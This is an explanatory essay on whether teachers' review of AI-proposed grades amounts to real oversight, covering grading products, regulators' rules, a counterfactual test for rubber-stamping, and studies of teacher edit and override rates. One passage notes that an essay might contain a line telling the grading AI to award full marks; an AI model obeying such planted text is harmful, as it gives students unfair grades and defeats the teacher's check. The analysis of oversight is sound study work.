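# Whether Teacher Review of AI-Proposed Grades Is Meaningful Oversight

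## How AI-proposed grading works and what the teacher is asked to check

In AI-assisted grading, software suggests grades and written comments for student work. Most current systems run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Schools and universities that allow AI-assisted grading usually require a teacher to review what the software proposes before the student sees it. ("Teacher" includes lecturers and teaching assistants who grade.) This requirement protects students only if the review catches mistakes, and a teacher can fall into approving whatever the software proposes.

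Teachers use AI grading tools because grading is slow. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, describes a class of 50 students who each submit a 1,500-word economics essay. A lecturer who reads every essay once and writes 200 words of feedback on each reads and writes a total of 85,000 words for a single assignment, close to the length of Orwell's *1984*.

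### From the essay to the proposed grade

Grading starts with a rubric, which typically lists a few criteria for the assignment, such as relevance or grammar, with several levels for each and a number of points for each level. The software sends the rubric, the student's work and some instructions to a language model, which generates a proposed grade, reasons for the grade and a comment addressed to the student. In the review, the teacher accepts, edits or replaces the proposed grade, and the result becomes the student's grade.

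Canvas, a learning platform common in universities, is a current example. Its maker, Instructure, made AI grading available to all Canvas customers on 18 April 2026, though an administrator has to switch it on. According to Instructure's *How do I use the IgniteAI Grading Assistance for SpeedGrader*, the teacher opens one student's submission and clicks "Auto-Evaluate", and a rating and a comment appear beside each criterion in the rubric. The teacher can change any of these before clicking "Submit Assessment". Students see a label that marks the evaluation as AI-assisted.

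*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) describes a more elaborate version for university mathematics. The instructor supplies the questions, the rubric and, if possible, a few graded answers. The software breaks the rubric into small, separate criteria, each with a maximum score. For every answer, the model then returns a score, the evidence for it in the student's work, a comment and a confidence figure from 0 to 100. A further pass compares answers across students and flags scores that look inconsistent or uncertain. The instructor reviews the flagged cases and approves, revises or rejects them. Sapkota and Murshed tested only the scoring step on real exam papers; the other steps are proposals.

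In their test, they ran each model twice on the same exam, once with strict instructions that demanded full justification and once with lenient ones that gave credit for sound ideas in imperfect form. The scores shifted, and under the lenient instructions all six models came closer on average to the human graders' scores. So a proposed grade depends partly on wording that the teacher may never see. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exams regulator Ofqual, also points out that a generative model may not give the same answer the same mark twice, and that its confidence figures may not match its accuracy.

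### What differs between products

Some tools propose only a comment. In February 2026 Google added a "Help me write" button to Classroom, its platform for schools. According to Google's *Educators can now get help drafting personalized guidance on written assignments* (2026), its Gemini model drafts feedback, which the teacher edits before sharing. The teacher alone decides the grade. According to Tushara's *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (2026), Singapore's education ministry has built Markly, a tool that helps teachers give detailed feedback on geography essays and will later cover English, history and social studies.

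Other tools propose both a grade and comments, and they differ in how the teacher approves them. In Canvas, the teacher works through one submission at a time. Kira, a learning platform with a "Grading Studio" for the 2026–27 school year, separates grading from release. A teacher can have the AI grade several students in parallel, and the results are held until the teacher clicks "Release". The teacher can open a score to see how the AI arrived at it, for example a 75% made up of level 2 for relevance and level 2 for grammar, but can also release every grade for the assignment at once from a single page. Kira tells teachers that their final review happens at this point, but the steps it describes don't require them to open each result first.

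Companies also differ in how firmly they ask teachers to review the AI's work. Instructure tells teachers that they must review and approve everything the AI generates. Benchmark Universe's *AI Grading Assistant*, a help page for a set of American reading programmes, only encourages teachers to look at the student's work and override scores where necessary. The tool may give a zero to a response that is off topic or in an unexpected language, so teachers have reason to check its zeros.

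Instructure's list of limitations is a better guide to what the teacher should check than its general advice. The Canvas tool does not verify factual claims, judge whether cited sources are credible, check word count or citation style, or flag harmful or sensitive content. It also has only limited defences against attempts to manipulate it, which might include a line in the essay telling the AI to award full marks. These checks are left to the teacher, who has to read the essay to make them. Comparing the proposed ratings with the rubric would not reveal, for example, that the essay's main source does not exist.

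### Why institutions rely on the review

Doubts about AI grading mostly concern accuracy, bias and responsibility, and teacher review is the standard answer to all three. A study raising doubts about accuracy appeared as recently as August and was covered in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). On bias, Williamson cites studies in which AI marking performed differently for different demographic groups.

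In England the rule is strictest for public qualifications such as GCSEs and A levels, where Ofqual (2024) told exam boards that they may not use AI as the sole marker. Its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and it feared that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency would make results unfair. Ofqual updated the policy in July 2026 but did not change its regulatory approach, according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice for teachers of deaf children.

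Universities set their own rules for coursework and promise human review directly to students. The University of Exeter's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence in Marking and Feedback*, published in May 2026, requires a human subject expert to read the work, approve any AI output before release, and confirm that marks and feedback are "accurate, consistent, aligned to university expectations and free of bias". A teacher can judge accuracy from a single essay, but inconsistency and bias show up only across many essays, so a teacher who approves proposals one by one may never notice them.

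Responsibility seems to be the strongest argument for teacher review. Steven Swanson, an engineering teacher, built a grading tool that could send students grades and comments he hadn't seen. *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (Swanson, 2026) describes a student who was so happy about an encouraging comment that he had redone the work. Swanson had never read the comment. Nothing in it was inaccurate, but he removed the feature because the student wrongly believed that a teacher had judged his work.

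This matters when a student wants to contest a grade. Gordon and Walker (2025), in *LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback*, state that the London School of Economics will not accept challenges to academic judgement where staff have used AI-assisted feedback appropriately. This is the usual rule at British universities, and it makes sense if an academic made the judgement. The LSE therefore asks educators to do more than review. They do the primary reading, with some exceptions, and always decide the mark. If a university let the AI propose the grade and the academic approved it without judging the work, the same rule would leave the student with no human judgement and no way to object to its absence. Complaints are an incomplete safeguard in any case. Swanson's students come to him when the tool has wrongly deducted points, but few students are likely to report a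 grade that is too high.

Not everyone accepts AI-proposed grading. BK Reader's *NYC Sets Limits on AI Use for Teachers* reports that New York City's March 2026 guidance treated AI-generated data on student performance as advisory, with the teacher deciding what a student knows. The 2026–27 policy, in New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, goes further and bars staff from using AI for grading. Copeland, who works in quality assurance at a business school, objects that when the teacher is barely involved, students are "deprived of their instructor's critical knowledge", a large part of what they came for.

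Thorough review can also conflict with the aim of saving time. Jisc, the British agency for technology in universities and colleges, has been running a year-long pilot of AI grading with human oversight required throughout. The interim findings, in *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026), include the worry that a teacher might glance over the work and the AI's feedback and click "next". Jisc does not attribute this to laziness alone. Institutions adopt the software to save time, which assumes teachers can trust it to some extent, and a teacher who checks everything thoroughly may wonder what the software is for. Williamson sees the same problem in public exams, where adding human review can cancel the efficiency gain.

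### How far human graders agree

The obvious standard for judging a proposed grade is the grade a human would give, but two competent people often give the same essay different grades. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* lists fatigue, inconsistency and "marker drift" (a gradual shift in a grader's standard) among the familiar causes. The association promotes technology in assessment, so it has an interest in making this point, but exam boards plainly accept it too, since they pay for double marking and moderation because of it. How closely markers agree also depends on the task. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, give the example of a ten-word spelling test, which different markers would all score the same. Williamson notes that the more freedom a task gives students, the harder it tends to be to mark consistently, and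 essays give students a great deal of freedom.

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which two graders independently give the same work the same grade. Researchers measure it in several ways, which can produce very different results. Suppose one teacher gives five essays 6, 7, 5, 8 and 4 out of 10, and a colleague gives the same essays 7, 7, 5, 6 and 4. Their agreement is 60% if only identical grades count, and 80% if grades within one point also count.

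- Exact agreement is the share of essays with identical grades: three of five, or 60%.
- Agreement within one point is four of five, or 80%.
- The mean absolute error is the average gap, ignoring its direction: (1 + 0 + 0 + 2 + 0) / 5 = 0.6 points.
- Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If the two teachers had dealt out these same grades at random, they would have matched 20% of the time, so kappa is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. A weighted version treats a gap of one point as less serious than a gap of four.

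Correlation is another common figure, and it is easy to misread. It measures how similarly two graders rank the essays. If one grader always gives exactly two points more than another, their grades correlate perfectly even though they never match.

The same measures can compare an AI with a human. In Sapkota and Murshed's study, the best models matched the human score exactly on about 22% of answers. It is hard to say how bad that is without knowing how often another instructor would have matched, and they had no second, independent set of human scores. They also acknowledge that the first set may itself contain noise. Careful experiments therefore need a benchmark better than one person's opinion, such as a grade that several experienced graders have settled on together. From here on, "fair grade" refers to that benchmark, the grade the work deserves under the rubric.

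### An invented class

Suppose a teacher has 120 essays to grade in whole points out of 10, and an AI system has proposed a grade and a comment for each. Twelve of the proposed grades are wrong by two points or more. For example, the system might give a 7 to an essay that deserves a 5, or a 6 to one that deserves an 8. The other 108 grades are within one point of the fair grade. The teacher doesn't know how many grades are off by two points or more, or which ones they are.

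This class is invented, and its numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic, not to estimate how often any real product errs. The threshold is two points because two careful teachers could reasonably differ by one point on a ten-point scale, but a two-point gap is harder to excuse.

If the essays are as long as Copeland's, the teacher has 180,000 words to read and 24,000 words of comments to write. The AI can write the comments, which saves more time than the word count suggests because writing is slower than reading. Under a rule like Exeter's, the teacher must still read all the essays. If the teacher released all 120 proposed grades without reading the essays or the proposals, 108 students would still get a grade within a point of the fair one, but the other 12 would get a grade that was off by more than a point.

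## What separates a meaningful review from a formality

In the hypothetical class, no one could tell from any of the 108 acceptable grades whether the teacher had read the essay. Reading would have made a difference mainly to the other twelve students, so meaningful review has to be defined by what the teacher does, or would do, when the AI proposes a wrong grade.

### The counterfactual test

When a teacher approves a proposed grade, the review was a real check if the teacher would probably have changed the grade had it been wrong. If the teacher would have approved a wrong grade just as readily as a right one, the approval was rubber-stamping.

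Whether a teacher catches a wrong proposal can depend on how wrong it is. A teacher who would reject an 8 for an essay that deserves a 3 might still approve a 7 for an essay that deserves a 5. In the invented class, a teacher who catches only the largest errors would miss most of the twelve wrong proposals.

The word "probably" leaves room for lapses. A teacher who would catch ten of the twelve wrong grades is reviewing the work, even though two students would still get the wrong grade. "Probably" means at least "more often than not", and a university might want a much higher standard for a final exam. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) also treats effective oversight as a matter of degree and leaves open how much a given setting needs.

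As it stands, the test has a hole. A teacher who changed every single grade would pass it, since the wrong ones would change along with the rest. So the definition needs a second half: had the proposal been right, the teacher would probably have left it alone. Put as rates, a good reviewer corrects a large share of the wrong proposals (the detection rate) and needlessly changes only a small share of the right ones. In rubber-stamping, the chance of approval is the same whether the proposal is right or wrong:

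P(approve | wrong) = P(approve | right)

An approval of that kind carries no information about the essay.

This test is easily confused with a stricter one, which is whether the teacher would have given the same grade without the AI. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on something like the stricter test in 2016, when it let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court upheld one man's sentence on the ground that the trial judge would have imposed it anyway. Green (2021) discusses the case at length in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and objects that there is no reason to use a score if it may only accompany decisions the judge would have reached without it. The same objection applies to grading. A teacher who hesitates between a 6 and a 7, and settles on 7 because the AI proposed it, has let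 the AI influence the grade but may still be a good reviewer, provided they would have rejected a proposed 9.

### Three teachers

Suppose Hannah, Peter and Joan each have 120 essays to grade with the help of an AI system.

Hannah approves all 120 proposed grades without opening an essay. The grades happen to be right, so every student is graded fairly. Her review of each grade still fails the test, because she would have approved them all the same way if twelve had been wrong.

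Peter gets the same 120 correct proposals. He reads each essay against the rubric and agrees with the AI every time, so his record is identical to Hannah's. Whether his review is meaningful depends on what he would have done with a wrong proposal. Reading the essays is good evidence that he would have corrected it, but not proof. If twelve of the proposals had been wrong and he had read every essay and still changed nothing, his review would have been a formality despite the many hours he spent on it.

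Joan has the class with twelve wrong grades. She doesn't read the essays either, but she wants the log to show some activity, so she picks 30 at random and gives each a different grade. On average she will change 3 of the 12 wrong grades and 27 of the 108 right ones. She approves the other 75% of each group, which makes her a rubber-stamper by the definition above, although she has overridden the AI on a quarter of the class. Her replacements are guesses, so her students are probably worse off than if she had approved every grade.

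When the AI is accurate, teachers will agree with it often whether or not they check its work, so frequent agreement is poor evidence that a review is a formality. Green found guidance documents that would treat a decision as automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. But in the invented class, a perfect reviewer would approve 108 of the 120 proposals, or 90%, and would approve 99% if the AI erred only once in a hundred essays.

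Disagreeing with an algorithm is no better evidence of a real check than agreeing with it. Green cites findings from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. These judges were using their discretion, but on Green's reading they mostly made the outcomes worse.

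In 2019, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, was concerned about reviewers who routinely agree with the system and also cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The second condition matters more. Most studies of teacher edits report how many grades teachers changed, but that count cannot show whether they genuinely assessed the proposed grades. The most direct evidence would come from planting wrong grades among the proposals and checking whether the teacher corrects them.

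### What a teacher needs in order to pass

A teacher can fail the test for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Sterz and colleagues propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each of these abstract terms corresponds to something concrete in grading.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to notice an error and know how to correct it. A teacher first needs to see the student's work. Seeing only the proposed grade and an AI-written summary of the essay would not be enough, because the summary could contain the same misreading that produced the grade. The teacher also needs the rubric and some idea of what the tool doesn't check, such as whether the essay's sources exist.

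Access is of little use to a reviewer who lacks the competence to judge the work. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because they think someone without it is unlikely to meet the other conditions. In schools it should be a separate condition, because the reviewer may not have taught the subject. A history teacher covering a colleague's chemistry class can read a whole answer about reaction rates without knowing whether it is right.

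In grade review, causal power is the authority to depart from the AI's proposed grade. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", choices that look real but make no difference, like a stop button that doesn't work. An "edit grade" field is a pseudo-option if the department later resets any grade that strays too far from the AI's. They distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive. If changing a grade takes ten clicks and approving it takes one, the teacher still has the authority to change it, but the design will discourage them from doing so.

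The self-control that Sterz and colleagues require is the ability to decide on an action, carry it out and keep one's attention on the task. Their example is a person who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that the mind wanders. The ninetieth essay of an evening may have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues also list time pressure among the things that undermine the other conditions. A teacher with three hours for 120 essays has 90 seconds for each, which is too little to read 1,500 words, let alone judge them.

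Finally, the teacher has to want to find errors. Laziness can get in the way, but it is probably not the most important obstacle. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager whose duties to prevent unfair hiring and to pick the best candidates conflict. A teacher faces a similar conflict when the AI grades too generously and the school judges staff by their students' results. Rules meant to make people careful can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues note that reviewers who have to file a report whenever they override the system may let a bad output stand because they doubt they could justify the change. A grading tool that required a written reason only for changed grades would encourage the same behaviour. Long experience with a reliable system can also make reviewers less willing to look for errors, an effect that psychologists call "learned carelessness". *Design Considerations for Human Oversight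 of AI* (2025) discusses the same four conditions and suggests that designers can make good intentions more likely by making the work satisfying, even if they cannot stop a reviewer who has bad ones.

Green argues that a list like this achieves little. He examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defined the term precisely. Together, they named three criteria: the human can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on its output. Green then reviewed the research on each. Judges already have the power to overrule algorithms, and often use it badly. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. People still rely too heavily on automated advice after training and after explicit instructions to verify it.

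This is strong evidence that authority, training and instructions don't guarantee that a reviewer will catch errors. It is somewhat weaker as a prediction about teachers. Most of Green's examples concern forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, where the reviewer cannot look up the answer and governments adopted the algorithm because it forecasts better than people do. Green argues that judging such a forecast is harder than making one. A teacher, by contrast, can read the essay being graded. A competent teacher with enough time ought to have a better chance of catching errors than a judge with a risk score, though it would take experiments to show how much better.

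Green's objection does expose a weakness in the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues count a person's knowledge as sufficient when it is enough to achieve the aim of the oversight, so a reviewer who keeps missing errors for lack of knowledge fails that condition by definition. This is reasonable as philosophy, but it means nobody can confirm the conditions just by checking that the reviewer has an edit button, a training course and a job description. The conditions help explain why a review fails, but the counterfactual test is still needed to find out whether it does.

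### Presence, approval and the legal wording

Institutions often describe a process as having "a human in the loop", which means only that a person is present. Approval also requires an action, usually a click, but neither presence nor approval amounts to review. When the ICO looked at how British employers use automated hiring tools, it found employers confusing the three. Most believed that their managers made the decisions and the software only supported them. *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who sees each candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green score. The manager was trained to review everyone, but studies the green candidates, glances at the red ones and rejects them. The ICO treats those rejections as fully automated, even though the manager clicked on each one. Similarly, a teacher who reads the essays near a grade boundary and approves the others without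 reading them would be giving only some students a meaningful review.

Data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". To prevent organisations from escaping this restriction by adding a person who only clicks to approve, the EU's data protection authorities require more than "a token gesture". According to Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the person must have "authority and competence to change the decision" and must assess all the relevant data. British law now uses the phrase "no meaningful human involvement". In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK regulator, the ICO, expects the human to meet its criteria for every decision about a person before the decision takes effect, and rejects spot checks as a substitute. The guidance mentions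 awarding grades as a decision that may be significant enough for the rules to apply.

The EU's Court of Justice offered another formula in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had turned a woman down after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and noted a finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judgment concerns credit and does not mention schools, but its approach of looking past the official decision-maker applies well to them. As a definition of token review, though, "draws strongly" is ambiguous. Hannah's and Peter's grades both match the AI's in every case, and only the counterfactual test distinguishes Hannah, who relied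 on the AI instead of judging, from Peter, who judged and agreed.

### Who takes the blame

A university can declare in a policy that teachers are responsible for every grade without giving them more time to check the grades. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have enough causal power, knowledge and self-control to affect it. On that view, the policy determines whom the university will hold to account, but a teacher's moral responsibility depends on the conditions in which they reviewed the grades.

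In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how a human operator with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made it worse, but engineers had designed the control room, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with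 a clogged pipe.

Green describes the same pattern with software. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the chief of police blamed the investigators, even though the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues more broadly that requiring human oversight lets an organisation take credit for the technology's successes and blame frontline employees for its failures.

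A teacher could easily end up in this position. The university buys the tool, sets the deadline, decides how many hours the grading is worth and requires the teacher to vouch for the grades, so the teacher is answerable for any that turn out to be wrong. People in such a role may also feel detached from the result. In an experiment on overseeing a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. If teachers react the same way, making them formally responsible for grades they cannot check may not make them more careful.

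The crumple zone concept does not excuse every reviewer. The operators at Three Mile Island could not see the water level, but a teacher can open the essay. Hannah is to blame if she had a free week and preferred not to read, but if she had only three hours, most of the blame belongs to whoever set that limit. Sterz and colleagues allow for cases in between, since on their account a reviewer and the organisation that deploys the system can both be responsible for the same failure.

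### Is the teacher the author of an unread grade?

Hannah's approval makes the grade official, and she has to answer for it. It is less clear whether the grade is hers in any other sense. A grade is a claim about a piece of work, for example that this essay deserves a 7 under this rubric. Hannah has no view on that because she hasn't seen the essay. If the student asks why it got a 7, Hannah can only repeat the AI's reasons.

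Hannah wrote the rubric and chose the tool, but that does not ensure that a grade expresses her standards if she never applied them herself. A rubric leaves a lot open to interpretation, as the shifting scores in Sapkota and Murshed's test showed. The ICO likewise does not count designing a system as involvement in the system's decisions, because the design comes long before any decision about a particular person.

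A better reply is that professors have always approved grades given by teaching assistants, and few people find this scandalous. But the assistant has read the essays and can explain the grades, whereas no person fills that role when Hannah approves an AI's proposal unread. Whether a language model can judge an essay is a separate dispute, and even if it can, that would not help a university that has promised its students a human judgement.

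A teacher can be the author of a grade that an AI proposed. Peter is the author of his 120 AI-proposed grades if he read the essays and would have given a different grade wherever the essay called for one. Hannah could still become the author of hers by reading the essays later, such as when a student complains. But by then she has already approved the grade, and she may read the essay looking for reasons to keep it.

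## How often teachers change AI grades and comments, and what the rates show

Most of the evidence about teacher review in real courses comes from counts of how often teachers changed what the AI proposed. The edit rate is the share of AI-drafted comments that teachers change before sending them. The override rate is the share of proposed grades, or of individual rubric judgements, that teachers replace with their own. The two rates should be considered separately because a teacher may shorten a comment without questioning the grade, or check the grade carefully and send every comment unchanged.

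### Comments on the Tutoria platform

*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 AI-drafted comments that 117 teachers had reviewed on Tutoria, a platform for short written answers. The data came partly from controlled studies and partly from ordinary teaching, including chemistry in Brazilian high schools and introductory computer science in higher education. Teachers edited 22.2% of the comments and sent the other 1,050 exactly as drafted. Many drafts were word-for-word repeats of others, but the edit rate is similar if each distinct draft counts once, at 21% (177 of 834).

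Teachers varied widely around this average. Half edited fewer than 6% of their comments, while the top tenth edited about two-thirds or more. Borchers and colleagues write in their discussion section that more than half of the teachers never edited a comment, but by their own count 60 of the 117 teachers edited at least one, so just under half (57) edited none.

Even those 57 may not all habitually approve comments. Teachers reviewed 11.5 comments each on average, with a standard deviation of 39.6, so a few must have reviewed far more than the rest, and others probably saw only a handful. A teacher who edits one comment in five would still make no edits in a batch of five about a third of the time.

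On Tutoria, the teacher first reads the student's answer and tags all or part of it as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The language model then drafts a comment from the question, the answer and the tag. The teacher has already judged the answer by then and reviews only the comment, so the 77.8% doesn't measure how often teachers would accept a grade from an AI.

When teachers edited comments, they mostly shortened them. The average length of the edited comments fell from 48 words to 41, and their meaning stayed close to the drafts (0.88 on a computer measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical). The share of these comments that offered explanations or strategies fell from 60% to 48%. A few edits were more substantial. One teacher replaced a draft that began by congratulating the student with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." Another kept the verdict of "correct"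 but added a warning about plagiarism, and a third translated an English comment into Portuguese. An edit rate counts these changes the same way as a trimmed sentence.

Some evidence suggests that teachers edited in response to the drafts and not just out of personal habit. Borchers and colleagues trained models to predict from a draft's text alone whether a teacher would edit it, then tested them on teachers whose data had not been used in training. Given one edited and one unedited draft, the best model would pick the edited one about 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing, though the confidence interval reaches down to 54%. So teachers probably noticed something about the drafts they changed, and it may often have been the length, since they tended to edit longer drafts.

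Borchers and colleagues cite an earlier experiment as evidence that teachers often forward AI comments with little or no change. In that experiment, reported in *Empowering Instructors with AI*, Xavier, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) tested an AI feedback platform with 65 higher-education instructors and found that it helped them give more detailed and personal feedback in less time. The two studies may not be independent, because they share four authors and the Tutoria data include earlier controlled studies of the platform.

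### Rubric judgements in the FeedbackWriter trial

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about grades. It reports a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. The system they used, FeedbackWriter, splits the grading of an essay into about 35 rubric items, such as whether the student identifies almond milk and oat milk as substitutes in consumption. For each item, a language model (GPT-4o) highlights the relevant sentences, marks the item as met or missing, and drafts a comment. The teaching assistant can reverse the judgement by clicking a checkbox. The box for the final comment starts empty, so no comment reaches the student unless the teaching assistant puts it there.

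There were two writing assignments, each with a first draft and a final version. About half of the assistants had the AI's suggestions for the first assignment, and the rest had them for the second. When grading without the AI, they used a matching interface with the same rubric and bank of comments from earlier semesters.

The assistants kept 21,523 of the AI's rubric judgements (88.7%) and changed 2,747 (11.3%). These totals are hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' per-essay averages, which imply only about 2,000 changes across the 703 essays that assistants graded with the AI, or an override rate nearer 8%.

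The rate also fell sharply between assignments. On first drafts, assistants changed 4.7 judgements per essay in the first assignment and 0.7 in the second, or roughly 13% and 2% of the items. Lu and colleagues attribute the fall to the rubric, which was more explicit the second time and so harder for the AI to misread. This is plausible, but the two groups had swapped places, so different assistants reviewed the AI's work on the second assignment, and a less careful group would also have lowered the rate.

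Comments followed a different pattern. With the AI's help, assistants sent 6,121 comments, of which 3,141 began as AI drafts and 1,348 came from the comment bank. They edited 806 of these 4,489 comments, about 18%, which is close to the edit rate on Tutoria. But the AI had drafted a comment for each of nearly 25,000 rubric items, and assistants used only about 13% of those drafts. The 18% edit rate leaves out the drafts they didn't use, so an edit rate is hard to interpret without knowing which drafts the researchers counted.

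Some of the edits are good evidence that the assistants read the students' answers. One student had called two goods "substitutes", where the rubric required "substitutes in consumption". The assistant kept the AI's guiding question and added another, "What kind of substitutes are they?" That question would be difficult to write without reading the student's answer. Assistants also pointed students to particular passages, and replaced several narrow comments with a broader one when a student had misunderstood the whole concept.

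Students' essays improved by 23 percentage points between first draft and final version when assistants had the AI, and by 17 points when they didn't. After adjusting for the quality of the first draft and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimated the effect at half a standard deviation (d = 0.50), or roughly two more rubric items satisfied. An effect that size would move an average student to about the 70th percentile. But the two groups of students did about equally well on a test taken after the final version was due. The assistants spent about as long grading with the AI as without it.

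This is a good result for AI-assisted feedback, but it shows little about the value of the review. No group of students received the AI's comments without an assistant's approval, so the gain could have come from the AI's drafts, the assistants' changes to them, or both. The measure of quality is also slightly biased towards the system, because Lu and colleagues scored the essays with the same AI procedure that judged the rubric items during grading. Students who followed the AI's hints were therefore revising towards the rubric as the AI interpreted it.

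### Overrides on other platforms

The lowest override rate comes from Studitory, an Australian website where high-school students prepare for the leaving exam in New South Wales. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site processed 3,166 answers in the five weeks to 7 March 2026 and that users manually overrode the mark on 92 of them, or 2.91%. Nobody recorded a reason for the changes, and the paper does not identify who made them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the logs cannot separate people who agreed with a mark from people who just didn't revise it.

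The override rate is also uncertain because the logs hold only 544 AI marking entries for the same five weeks, and it is unclear how these relate to the 3,166 answers. If the AI marked only 544 answers, the rate would be 17%. Xu and colleagues also designed the system to mark answers without a person checking each one, so many of the marks may have had no review.

A separate test suggests that some of the marks were open to dispute. Xu and colleagues compared their system with one human tutor. On a four-mark economics question, the tutor gave full marks to a "model response", while the system gave it 1. Its designers had set it to require arguments on both sides whenever a question used the word "discuss", a rule that Xu and colleagues concede was wrong. A student who got such a mark on the live site might well have assumed that the system was right.

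At the other extreme, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CoGrader*, found that reviewers changed 64% of the AI's scores and comments, though they don't report the two separately. The 12 participants were university instructors and doctoral students with teaching experience, who graded five project reports from a master's course on data visualisation. They had 50 minutes to explore the software and grade the reports, or at most ten minutes per report on average. The software's design also encourages changes, because instructors choose a few reports as benchmarks and correct the AI's assessment of those before it regrades the rest. All 12 said they had looked at nearly every comment the AI suggested. It is risky to assume that a teacher grading 120 essays at home would review the AI's work as closely as people grading five reports in a study.

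Logs from schools tend to record how much work the AI graded, not how much teachers changed. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), a typical example, covers a pilot in which 19 secondary teachers collected 936 pieces of student work. In over three-quarters of the classrooms, the AI scored more than 80% of what students handed in. Some teachers let students start the AI grading themselves. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) comes a little closer to measuring review, with survey answers from 13 of the 19 teachers in a pilot. Most made minor changes to the rubrics the AI had written, and none made major ones. A rubric shapes every grade that follows, so those changes may matter more than edits to single comments, but they don't show whether teachers checked the grades.

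### Two teachers in the invented class

Suppose Ruth and Martin each review the 120 proposed grades from the invented class, 12 of which are wrong. Ruth changes 24 grades but corrects only 2 of the wrong ones. Martin changes 10 grades, all of them wrong, and corrects each one.

| | Ruth | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Grades changed | 24 | 10 |
| Override rate | 20% | 8% |
| Wrong grades corrected, out of 12 | 2 | 10 |
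| Detection rate | 17% | 83% |
| Acceptable grades changed, out of 108 | 22 | 0 |

Ruth is slightly more likely to change an acceptable grade (20%) than to correct a wrong one (17%), but a head of department who saw only the override rates would think Ruth was the more careful reviewer. If half of the 22 needless changes moved a grade two points or more from the fair one, the class would end up with 21 wrong grades, compared with 12 if Ruth had approved everything.

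The arithmetic behind the table is general. If every change to a wrong grade corrects it, then:

override rate = (share wrong × detection rate) + (share acceptable × needless change rate)

For Martin this is 0.1 × 0.83 + 0.9 × 0, or about 8%. A teacher who changed 10 acceptable grades and missed all 12 wrong ones would also have an override rate of 8%. The platform's log records only the override rate. It doesn't show what share of the AI's grades were wrong, or what shares of the wrong and acceptable grades the teacher changed.

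If someone has separately measured how often the AI is wrong, a low override rate limits the share of errors a teacher could be catching. A teacher cannot correct more wrong grades than the number of grades they change, so that share can be no higher than the override rate divided by the AI's error rate. If the AI errs on 10% of essays and a teacher changes 3% of its grades, the teacher is catching at most 30% of the errors. If the AI errs on only 3%, the same teacher might be catching all of them.

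### An expert's check of FeedbackWriter

Lu and colleagues measured the AI's accuracy to find out whether it could score the essays for their trial. A human expert judged 60 of the essays, chosen at random, on all 35 rubric items, which took more than 13 hours. The AI agreed with the expert on 84.6% of the 2,100 judgements, so by the expert's standard it was wrong on 15.4%. Two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the expert only about one percentage point more often.

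The assistants changed 11.3% of the AI's judgements, which is less than the AI's error rate of 15.4%. If both figures applied to the same essays, the assistants could have caught at most 73% of the errors, and fewer if they also changed some correct judgements. With the lower count of changes, about 8%, the maximum is roughly half. This suggests that the assistants left a fair number of wrong judgements unchanged.

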